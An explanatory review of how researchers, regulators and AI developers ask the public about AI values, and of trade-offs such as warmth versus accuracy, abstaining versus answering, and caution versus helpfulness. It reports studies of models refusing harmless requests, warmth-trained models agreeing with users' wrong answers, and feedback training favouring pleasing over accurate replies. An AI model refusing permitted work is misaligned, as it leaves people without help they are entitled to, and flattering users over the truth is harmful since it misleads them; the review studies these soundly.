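# Asking the public about AI values when costs and unsolved problems are disclosed

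## What it means to ask about AI values with the costs shown

Regulators, academic researchers and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems regularly use surveys, workshops and multi-day panels to ask the public how those systems should behave. The answers tend to favour qualities that few people would object to, such as accuracy, friendliness or fairness. But more of one quality can mean less of another, and nobody yet knows how to deliver some of them reliably. Participants seldom hear about either problem.

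A survey could ask, "How important is it that an AI assistant is warm?" It could also disclose a drawback first: "Training AI assistants to be warmer has raised their share of wrong answers by about seven percentage points on average. How important is it that an AI assistant is warm?" Both questions are hypothetical, but *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) measured this increase across five language models, the kind of system that runs a chatbot.

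### The basic terms

Both versions draw out a value preference, a person's view of which qualities an AI system should have or put first. It is a stated preference because the person gives it in answer to a question. An observer could also infer a preference from behaviour, such as which of two chatbots someone keeps using. Elicitation is any procedure for drawing out preferences, from a one-line survey item to a five-day jury. The extra sentence in the second version is a trade-off disclosure, a statement given before people answer of what they would have to give up in one value to get more of another.

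Both versions use an importance rating, in which respondents say how much a value matters without having to give up anything else. They can therefore tick "very important" even after reading about the wrong answers. In a trade-off question, respondents must accept less of one value to get more of another. They might have to choose between a warm assistant that gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and a plainer one that gets 13 wrong.

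An unsolved problem is something that developers cannot yet do reliably or researchers cannot yet settle. A wish that depends on solving one may be impossible to fulfill, whatever trade-offs the respondent accepts. Suppose a respondent wants an assistant that never agrees with a false belief. Developers cannot guarantee "never" because, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), no training process can cover every situation that turns up in real use. A survey that mentioned only a loss of warmth would leave this respondent thinking that she could have her guarantee by accepting a colder assistant.

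Many writers on AI distinguish values from preferences. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) treats the preferences users express while working with an AI system as a contested proxy for their values. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, describe a hierarchy in which shared values can limit individual preferences. A survey answer does not reveal whether it reflects a value or a preference. One respondent may choose a warm tone as a matter of taste, while another may choose it because they think it wrong to leave a distressed person with a cold machine. The term "value preference" covers both. The difference may matter once respondents see a cost, since people would presumably give up a taste sooner than a conviction.

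### Who asks, and why

Developers ask the public about AI values because they have to write a model specification, an account of how their models should behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. Whoever writes such a document decides how an assistant treats a very large number of people who never chose its defaults. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) says the company consulted the public because no single institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone. It recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Anthropic (2026) surveyed more people in less depth, asking nearly 52,000 Americans to pick their top hopes for AI from one list and rate their worries on another. The company argued that the firms building AI should not be the only ones to set its direction. Respondents seemed to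 agree, since only 15% trusted AI companies to make such decisions.

Regulators have a different problem, because their rules must rest partly on what people will accept, and technical advice does not settle that. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare advises the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK. In the commission's *Research Engagement Report*, its chairs write that expertise alone cannot answer every question that AI raises. The commission gathered views through written evidence, polls, focus groups and roundtables. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) added deliberative research, for which the polling company Ipsos brought 78 people together in three workshops.

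The choice of method can depend on how much explanation the trade-offs need. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), considered using surveys and focus groups to inform its guidance on explaining AI decisions, but decided the subject was too complex for them. It helped commission two citizens' juries instead, according to its *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019). A citizens' jury is a small, demographically mixed group that hears witnesses over several days and then votes. Each of these juries had 18 members and sat for five days, long enough for an expert to explain that a more accurate system might make decisions that are harder to explain.

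Researchers often ask the public about AI values to learn whether developers' assumptions about "human values" hold outside the places where developers live. In its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, reports consulting more than 6,000 people across 70 countries in seven online rounds. Academic teams have run smaller, more controlled studies, which provide most of the evidence on costs.

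### How an answer can reach a model

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue a passage plausibly but has no particular way of behaving. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. People's preferences enter mainly at this stage, through human feedback or written principles.

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict those picks, then uses its predictions as a score and adjusts the language model to produce responses that score well. As Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out, a pick does not record why the rater preferred a response or how strongly, and the method combines every consideration into one number. People can also miss the drawbacks of the response they pick. In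 a sample of 50 conversations, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found two in which the user had chosen the response with the most factual mistakes. If a developer trains on enough picks like these, the model learns to favor pleasing responses over accurate ones, even though no rater decided that it should.

Developers can also shape a model through written principles. Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training. Claude uses the document to write practice conversations and to rank possible responses, and both can become training material for later versions. OpenAI trains its models towards the Model Spec and tests them against it. In either case, a member of the public could in principle influence a model by getting a sentence changed, without rating thousands of responses.

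OpenAI carried out this whole process in 2025. Participants read prompts on contested subjects, ranked four candidate responses to each and explained their rankings. A separate AI model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. Where the two rankings differed most, researchers and an automated system drafted amendments for internal review. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility.

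Public answers can also shape how developers measure a model. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had participants rate criteria for a good response from −10 to +10, turned the ratings into scoring sheets, and graded several OpenAI models against them. CIP's consultations have influenced evaluation less directly. CIP's *Democracy and AI* lists Meta, Cohere, and the British and American AI safety institutes among the partners that used the results to test assumptions and plan evaluations.

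None of these routes guarantees the behaviour that people asked for. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can produce unintended behaviour, and Anthropic tells readers of the constitution to keep the gap between intention and reality in mind. So a preference can pass the survey and the review and enter the document without reliably showing up in the model's behaviour, and participants who rank sample responses on a screen have no way of knowing this.

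### What participants have not been told

OpenAI acknowledged as a limitation of its 2025 exercise that participants "judged behavior differences in isolation, without weighing tradeoffs between principles". For example, they assessed erotica without considering children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot. The company concluded that it needed methods that give participants more context and more time to deliberate.

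OpenAI's reviewers did weigh those trade-offs. They considered whether a permissive rule might enable mass manipulation, whether a model could reliably infer what a user intends, and what was practical to deploy. Reliably inferring intent is an unsolved problem in the sense given above. So after the public had answered, staff weighed those answers against costs and technical limits. Participants might have reached the same conclusions with the same information, but the design did not give them the chance.

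Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, who work outside the industry, analysed the PRISM survey, in which 1,500 people in 75 countries described in their own words how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. Most respondents wrote a few sentences without much deliberation. For future work, they recommended asking people directly about particular values, "alongside information regarding potential trade-offs or unresolved problems". One such trade-off was between warmth and accuracy. They wrote that a user would ideally learn about this conflict and then have to prioritise one of the two.

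In a later OpenAI publication using data from the same participants, Hitzig and colleagues wrote that people who evaluate responses are weighing competing values, such as empathy against directness. This can be consistent with the account above, because the two concern different tradeoffs. A participant comparing four responses can see how they differ in tone, so she gives up some empathy when she picks the blunt one. But she can't see how often a model trained on her choice would get its facts wrong, or how the same default would affect a fourteen-year-old. Rating criteria separately hides even the visible tradeoffs, since a participant may give every item +10. Nobody asked the raters how long an answer they were willing to read, and Hitzig and colleagues note that satisfying some of the fuller lists would take an overly long one.

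The foreword to MHRA's *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings* (2026) gives some official support to the idea that disclosure matters. In it, the chairs of the healthcare commission wrote that views "become more nuanced" when people can explore real examples and consider practical trade-offs. This is only suggestive, because the remark doesn't separate the effect of examples from the effect of trade-offs, and a "more nuanced" view might be a different choice or the same choice with more reasons.

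### Two questions to keep apart

Experiments can test whether people's answers about AI values change when they learn of the costs and unsolved problems. Even if the answers hardly change, a developer still has to decide how to present this information, because it might owe participants the information regardless, much as a doctor owes it to a patient who will probably consent anyway. The presentation can also affect the results, since a one-sided briefing can change answers a lot without showing anything about informed opinion.

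A change in answers also needs interpreting, because it may reflect a changed preference or only a changed question. A respondent might rate warmth "very important" in the first version of the opening question and "fairly important" in the second. She may now care less about warmth, or she may always have cared more about correct answers than about warmth and had no chance to say so in the first version.

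It also matters whether the stated cost was measured or assumed. Ibrahim and colleagues measured theirs, while the ICO's jurors chose among hypothetical systems that were 75% accurate with a full explanation, 85% accurate with a partial one, or 95% accurate with none. The ICO acknowledged that some experts consider the conflict between accuracy and explainability (how far people can learn, in ordinary terms, how a system reached its decision) artificial, but kept it because jurors needed a clear choice. An assumed cost like this can show how people weigh two values against each other, but not what they would have to give up in practice.

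Several kinds of study bear on the two questions. Surveys that name no cost supply the baseline, and experiments that state the cost to some people and withhold it from others test most directly whether answers change. In a choice experiment, people choose between options whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice. For *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), 839 people in four countries each made eleven choices between two AI systems with different traits. If the features come in stated amounts, such a study can yield an exchange rate, meaning how much of one value a person would give up for a stated amount of another, but it does not show what the same person would have said if no cost had been mentioned. Citizens' juries reveal the reasons behind a choice, but very few people take part. A deliberative poll surveys a representative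 sample before and after balanced briefing, small-group discussion and questions to experts. It can therefore record a change in answers, though the briefing is only one possible cause. Work on the design question compares question formats and examines how organisers write and check participants' briefings.

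## Surveys that ask what people want without naming a cost

The surveys that serve as the baseline let people ask for a quality without giving anything up for it.

### What people ask for in their own words

PRISM, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed, surveyed English-speaking crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Its British and American samples matched the national census. One question asked participants to imagine telling an AI language model how to behave and to describe, in two to five sentences, the traits or features it should always show. They could also list behaviour they did not want and say how the model should adapt to different settings. The question did not suggest that more of one trait might mean less of another. The median participant spent 13 minutes on the survey's roughly 20 questions, and answers to this one averaged 40 words.

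To count the wishes, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale adapted ValueCompass, a list of values based on a psychological theory long used across cultures. An answer scored 1 on a value if the person asked for it, −1 if they asked for the opposite and 0 if their view was mixed or unclear. One person coded every answer, a second coded a tenth of them, and a language model coded the full set as a comparison. The two people reached a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The first coder and the model reached 0.51, though the first coder, unlike the second, had seen the model's results before coding the full set. This moderate agreement makes the percentages below less reliable than they look, especially for friendliness, which the two people interpreted differently.

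| Value | Share who asked for it | Typical requests |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% | Be factual, accurate, unbiased |
| Friendliness and care | 23% | Be kind, patient, supportive |
| Usefulness | 22% | Be informative, solve problems |
| Politeness | 22% | Be respectful, avoid harsh language |
| Protection from harm | 21% | Warn users, refuse to help terrorists |
| Being easy to understand | 19% | Use plain language, keep it short |
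| Prudence | 18% | Admit uncertainty, ask clarifying questions |

Truthfulness is the only value that more than a quarter of participants requested, and nobody asked for its opposite. People most often rejected an AI that pushes its own opinions or tries to influence users, which 18% opposed. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale label the sixth row "interpretability", but most of the people counted there wanted readable or concise answers. Only some wanted the model to be open about its methods or sources, so the 19% does not measure demand for explainability.

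People may leave out what they take for granted, so a missing request does not show indifference. The order of the table is also not an order of priority, because a participant could ask for truth, kindness and brevity together without giving anything up. The gap between 49% and 23% shows which wish occurred to more people, but not which one they would keep if they had to choose.

### The same word for different wishes

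Most of the 729 people who asked for truth wrote little more than "factual" or "accurate". Of those who explained what they meant, some wanted the AI to present all sides so that they could form their own view. Others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts, and a smaller group wanted claims that had passed peer review or fact-checking. A few wanted knowledge even when it is unpopular, and one wanted the model to "reject political correctness if it hinders knowledge".

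These wishes can conflict. If someone asks whether a vaccine is safe, a model that follows expert consensus will answer differently from one that gives every worldview equal weight, and each has supporters who would call it the truthful one. In one PRISM conversation, a user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and regarded the factually correct replies as propaganda. So even if every survey respondent asked for truth, a developer would still have to choose between these approaches.

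Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found disagreement on two other subjects. One was how human-like an AI should be, which about 15% of participants mentioned. Of those, 57% wanted it to be more like a person, 33% rejected this and 10% had mixed feelings. Supporters asked for warmth, humour and natural conversation, while opponents wanted the model to keep its distance, called human-like behaviour "very creepy", or worried that it would replace human relationships.

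Guardrails, the limits that developers put on what a model will say or do, came up in 11% of answers. Of the people who mentioned them, 65% were in favour, 23% against and 11% ambivalent. Opponents spoke of censorship and "watered down" answers. Ambivalent people often wanted warnings they could override, and some had encountered guardrails that misfired. One described a chatbot that refused to role-play coming out to a transphobic parent. Another hoped that an AI would be wise enough to detect what users really intend, which OpenAI's reviewers were unsure a model could do reliably.

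A few participants raised costs and technical limits without prompting. One asked for empathy but doubted that AI can show it. Another knew that an AI has no feelings but thought "a false compassion would go a long way". Many attached conditions, such as never sounding human unless the user asks for it. People can evidently think about values this way during a short survey, but too few did so for anyone to estimate how the rest would have answered.

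### Ranking finished answers

In its 2025 exercise, OpenAI had people rank finished answers rather than state abstract wishes. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, with four answers per prompt. Three of the answers were meant to cover a realistic range of opinion, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the fourth. About a third of participants lived in the US, and all could read English.

The participants agreed about 80% of the time with the AI model that ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure probably somewhat overstates how well the Spec matches participants' views. The ranking model was already trained on human preference data, which OpenAI thinks likely influenced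 how it interpreted the Spec, so it might have agreed with participants on some prompts regardless of the Spec's content.

One change OpenAI adopted was to its rule on political persuasion, which had allowed "general" persuasive content. The new rule allows content for a broad audience on any topic, including a specific politician, party or campaign, and still bans exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. OpenAI did not adopt two popular proposals. Many participants favoured political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its existing intentions but postponed the change until it had done more work on safeguards.

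In both cases, OpenAI objected because of something participants could not see in the four answers. A persuasive message written for one voter looks harmless on its own but causes trouble when someone sends a million like it. An erotic story does not show whether its reader is an adult. Participants could not respond to these objections because OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to them. OpenAI lists this among the study's limitations, along with the small sample, the preselected prompts and the doubtful legitimacy of a process with so many automated steps. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it is still investing in collective alignment.

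### Conflicts that researchers settle afterwards

The same participants supplied the data for CoVal, a dataset of rated criteria that Hitzig and colleagues published in January 2026. After ranking the answers to a prompt, each participant rated six ready-made criteria for a good response, using negative numbers for "avoid this" and positive numbers for "do this". Participants could also add and rate their own criteria, which nobody else saw. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

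Hitzig and colleagues released it in two versions. The full set keeps all the usable criteria, an average of 15 per prompt, even where they contradict each other. To make the core set, a language model and human reviewers rewrote the criteria as positive instructions, merged duplicates and kept up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings.

One prompt in the collection asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Its full set has 13 criteria. One of them would confine the answer to economics and avoid "moral or religious commentary" unless the user asks for it. Another would include the Islamic context that explains why people practise and accept polygyny there. A third would point out patriarchal power dynamics and the drawbacks for women. All three have a positive average rating. The core set keeps four instructions:

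- use a neutral tone without praise or condemnation
- give factual, cited economic advantages
- mention how polygyny affects gender equality
- explain the economics with simple analogies

The dispute over religion no longer appears, because neither side's criterion was kept. The request to discuss male power is now only a mention of gender equality, while the harmless point about analogies remains.

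No participant made these decisions. A participant who wanted the Islamic context never had to say whether she would give it up to keep the answer short and neutral. If she wrote that criterion herself, the people who wanted religion left out never saw it. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core set often reflects dominant views among their participants, and that any single score imposes a particular compromise where people are split.

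Hitzig and colleagues also tested whether the criteria could predict new rankings. For 140 of the prompts, 685 returning participants and 297 new ones ranked three answers: the original crowd's favourite, a rewrite of it that followed more of the criteria, and a rewrite that aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores predicted the crowd's average order better, getting 75% of pairs right with the full set of criteria and 76% with the core set. Individual differences partly cancel out in an average, which would explain the gap. On the four original answers, which varied more, the match was only about 60%, though the researchers warn that the two results are hard to compare.

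Four criteria predicted rankings as well as fifteen did, but I would not take this as strong evidence that the discarded conflicts mattered little. All three answers came from the same favourite, so they may hardly have differed on a disputed point such as religion. Participants were again choosing between finished answers without being shown any cost.

An earlier project dealt with conflict by selecting for consensus. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, had 1,002 American adults vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and add statements of their own. The team, from Anthropic and CIP, sorted the voters into two groups by their voting patterns. It then scored each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that would agree with it:

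GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Group-aware consensus (GAC) multiplies the levels of support in each group. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, which would have just missed the effective cut-off of 0.723. Multiplying protects a minority group, because strong dissent in either group is enough to exclude a statement. It also removes many of the subjects on which people would have to weigh one value against another.

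Moderators had already cut the participants' 1,127 statements to 275. Most of their reasons were routine, such as duplication or nonsense, but they also removed wishes that a written constitution could not deliver, such as that the AI should report illegal activity or keep up with all current events. This made sense for training, but as a result voters never learned that these wishes were out of reach or said what they would want instead.

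Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's version showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. Because the votes showed little polarisation, Huang and colleagues suggested that public participation might transcend partisan divides. That may be so, but voters could agree that a chatbot should be friendly and that it should be objective without considering cases where it cannot be both. Huang and colleagues concede that they left such trade-offs "up to the model", and that settling them would take much more human input.

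### Naming a conflict without its size

A survey from 2022 went a step further. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, questioned a representative sample of Americans, a group of crowdworkers and a group of people who work on AI. After dropping those who failed attention checks, they had 516, 607 and 140 people respectively. Each person did three tasks:

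1. Pick the five most important values for AI systems from a list of 12.
2. Rate how important particular values are in a given setting, such as a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications.
3. Say which of two values developers should put first when the two conflict.

In the representative sample, 76% put safety in their top five, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. People could pick only five values, so those who chose privacy gave up the chance to pick another value, but nothing else. The ratings in the second task separated the values even less, since people generally rated them very or extremely important. AI practitioners gave lower ratings on average than the public, and they picked fairness more often.

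The third task named a cost. In one version, participants read that collecting as little sensitive data as possible might make a system's predictions less accurate, and then chose between privacy and performance. Most chose privacy, although both had been popular in the first task. When the choice was between fairness and performance, the representative sample split almost evenly. Across the three groups, people tended to favour performance in a medical clinic and fairness in a bank.

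This task asked a different question, so its answers do not show that anyone changed their mind. But they did separate values that the first two tasks had left close together. Jakesch and colleagues told participants only that accuracy might fall, not by how much. A person who would protect privacy if it meant one extra wrong diagnosis in a thousand might not do so if it meant fifty.

### Whether people know what drives their choices

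All of these methods assume that people can report what they want. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on the narrow question of when office workers would like an AI to draft an email for them. The researchers wrote 16 scenarios covering every combination of four factors: whether the email was urgent, whether it was hard or easy to write, whether the sender was more or less important, and whether the request was routine or novel. Fifty people each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and chose the one in each pair where they would rather have help. Afterwards, they ranked the four factors by importance.

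Urgency came first in those rankings, with an average position of 2.06, but it had almost no relationship with the choices. The effort of writing the email predicted them best, with a correlation of about 0.6. Urgency came up in 20% of the reasons people gave on the spot and in 66% of their reflections at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that a deadline sounds more professional than a wish to avoid hard work.

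The paper describes this as a complete inversion of preferences, which overstates it. Participants had not overlooked effort, which had an average position of 2.18 in their rankings, almost level with urgency. The stated rankings were also only slightly worse at predicting choices. A rule that weighted the factors by those rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, against 61.3% for a rule based on the choices themselves, which had the advantage of weights drawn from the same data. Both the rankings and the choices were answers about imaginary emails, so the study compares two kinds of stated preference. It still gives a reason for caution about surveys like PRISM, because a general list of desired traits is more like the ranking at the end than like the choices.

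Actual choices have a different weakness, which is that people may choose an inaccurate answer without noticing its errors. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale fact-checked their 50 PRISM conversations, only 12 contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. Two users picked the answer with the most mistakes, but they may have cared about accuracy as much as anyone, since most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong figure or an invented book by a real author. An expert on Italian comics did catch a model making things up, after testing it on that subject. Two mistaken picks are far too few to estimate how often users choose the less accurate answer.

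Surveys that name no costs can still help someone design a study that does. The PRISM answers suggest that a question about truthfulness should specify whether it means expert consensus, cited sources or a range of views, and that a question about warmth should allow for people who do not want any. People inside a company would find it hard to guess these disagreements. But when a model can satisfy only one of two popular wishes, these surveys give little guidance on which one people would keep, and even the answers that Jakesch and colleagues collected do not show how large a loss would change the choice.

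## Which costs and unsolved problems there are to disclose

A survey can only disclose costs that somebody has established, and the evidence for them comes from tests on AI systems, not on people. That evidence can support the claim that a cost is unavoidable, that it holds for present methods, or that it is only an assumption.

A necessary cost is one that no system could avoid, however well its developers built it. Fairness provides a well-known example. Suppose a bank's system flags loan applicants who are likely to default. In one group of 100 applicants, 50 would default, and in another group of 100, 20 would. The system flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second. In both groups, 80% of those it flags would default, and it catches 80% of the defaulters. Yet it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 reliable payers in the first group (20%) and 4 of the 80 in the second (5%). Alexandra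 Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an imperfect system cannot equalise all three percentages when the groups default at different rates, so people have to choose which kinds of fairness they want from it.

A cost that holds for present methods is one that researchers have measured in real systems but that better training might reduce or remove. An assumed cost is one nobody has measured, such as the accuracy figures the ICO gave its jurors.

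### Warmth and accuracy

To measure the downsides of warmth, Ibrahim and colleagues trained existing models to be warmer and compared them with the originals. They selected 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had donated. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style, with more empathy and validating language, without changing its meaning or facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two Llama models, one from Mistral and one from Qwen. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

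The researchers gave both versions of each model questions from four standard tests, chosen because the answers can be checked and mistakes could do harm.

| Test | What it covers | Rise in wrong answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| MASK Disinformation | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

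After adjusting for differences between models and tests, error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test, so the average relative increase was about 60%.

The accuracy gap between warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote. It grew to 11.9 points when the question included a sentence expressing sadness, and was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is London"). Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.24 points. The people who most want a warm assistant may therefore also lose the most accuracy by using one.

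The abstract reports a rise in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, well above the average for plain questions. That range is better read as what can happen with some models and some messages than as the usual effect of warmth. In the University of Oxford's announcement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) described it as "up to 30% less accurate", which is a different quantity. A model that drops from 90% to 60% accuracy has lost 30 percentage points, which is a third of its original accuracy.

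Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only to 6.99 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

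*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) changed somewhat between its first release and its publication in *Nature*. The first version ran the cold-style comparison on two models, and the published version added GPT-4o. The share of conditions in which cold models made significantly fewer errors than warm ones then fell from around 90% to 79%. The first version described the gap for sad users as nearly double the ordinary one, using a baseline of 6.8 points, while the published version used a baseline of 7.43 points and described the gap as 60% larger. The average effect on plain questions stayed the same, but the title softened from "makes them less reliable" to "can reduce accuracy".

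Ibrahim and colleagues found this effect with present methods, and they do not claim that every way of making a model warm would have it. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. It is not yet known whether these approaches would preserve both warmth and accuracy. All five models date from 2024, so the figure could be larger or smaller for the assistants people use now.

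### Answering and abstaining

When a model can't answer a question reliably, it can guess or respond "I don't know." Suppose it can answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, and its guesses on the other 50 are right one time in five. If it always guesses, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong. If it responds "I don't know" to those 50 instead, it avoids the 40 errors but loses 10 correct answers. To keep those 10 and still avoid the errors, it would need a way to separate its right guesses from its wrong ones.

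Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how leading models handle this choice. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced its test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm later removed questions that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals to answer. A rate of 50% therefore means that half of the responses that were not correct were wrong answers, not that half of all the model's answers were wrong. In the example above, the model that always guesses has a rate of 100%, although most of its answers are right.

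The table below covers four leading models in autumn 2026, using results from that page and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Some entries are approximate because they were calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
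| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gives roughly 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 5 for Gemini 4 Carbon, but Claude also gives 21 more right answers. A low rate also doesn't show that a model is knowledgeable. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the firm's leaderboard, at 8%.

Which model is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Artificial Analysis' overall score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores unanswered questions. On the earlier version of the test, the firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports 42 points for Argon and 43 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra had 63% right and about 19% wrong, while Argon had 50% right and about 8% wrong. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, Argon leads by about 35 to 25. Someone who wants a quick fact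 to settle an argument might still prefer Astra. Weighting right and wrong answers equally is a value judgment that the public could have made.

Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a model that withholds uncertain answers will withhold some correct ones. The size of the loss depends on how well the model's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, which developers can improve. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. It would therefore be wrong to tell participants that a more cautious model must have less knowledge.

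### Caution and helpfulness

Models that refuse dangerous requests also refuse some harmless ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) contrasts "How do I shoot someone?" with "Where can I shoot a good photo?". A model that reacts to the word "shoot" will refuse both. Kim and Kim trace part of the problem to safety training examples, which usually combine a stock refusal with a reason for it. The stock phrase makes models more likely to rely on superficial cues. Training on the reasons alone produced fewer needless refusals at a comparable level of safety.

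*Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce needless refusals without retraining the model. A language model writes by choosing each next word, or piece of a word, from a list of candidates. The researchers noticed that when a model wrongly refuses, the list still includes the beginnings of a helpful answer. Their method compares the model's probabilities with and without an extreme safety instruction, and uses the comparison to adjust how readily the model refuses. On five sets of test questions, it reduced refusals of harmless requests by 10.35% on average, while refusals of malicious ones rose by 0.13%. Caution and helpfulness both improved, so they are not strictly opposed.

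*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of language models, examines needless refusals and harmful compliance together because measuring either alone would mislead participants. A model that refused everything, for example, would never help a criminal but would also refuse harmless requests.

The cause of needless refusals is still unclear. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that existing remedies do little to explain why models reject harmless queries even when every example in their safety training was labelled correctly.

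Developers also knowingly accept some needless refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes classifiers, separate programs that block risky exchanges in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and expects the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless uses. They block fewer harmless uses than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but still intervene more often than those of another model, Opus 5.

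Better methods probably cannot eliminate needless refusals. A nurse and a poisoner can ask about a lethal dose in identical words, and a system given only those words cannot help one and refuse the other. A system can do better with information about who is asking. For example, Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. Participants may therefore have to give up some privacy, as well as some safety, to get fewer needless refusals.

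### Whether explanations cost accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether real systems require the choice between accuracy and explainability that the ICO put to its jurors. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), written on behalf of an American defence research agency, argues that the most accurate methods, such as neural networks, are often the hardest to explain. A short decision tree is easy to explain because a person can follow it as a series of yes-or-no questions, but it is often less accurate.

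In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin replied that this trade-off is rare in practice when the data consist of meaningful facts about each case. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

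Both sides assumed that people understand simple models better. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested this in two areas of public policy. They checked whether people could anticipate a model's output and identify the factor that mattered most to it, and asked how well people felt they understood the model. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The complex models could be as explainable as the simple ones, partly because extra information about a model sometimes confused people.

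Newer results suggest that whether interpretable models are less accurate depends on the data. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven interpretable models with seven standard ones on 20 datasets arranged in tables, like a bank's loan records, and found no strict trade-off. In *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025) had models infer star ratings from written reviews and found that accuracy generally rose as models became harder to interpret, with some exceptions.

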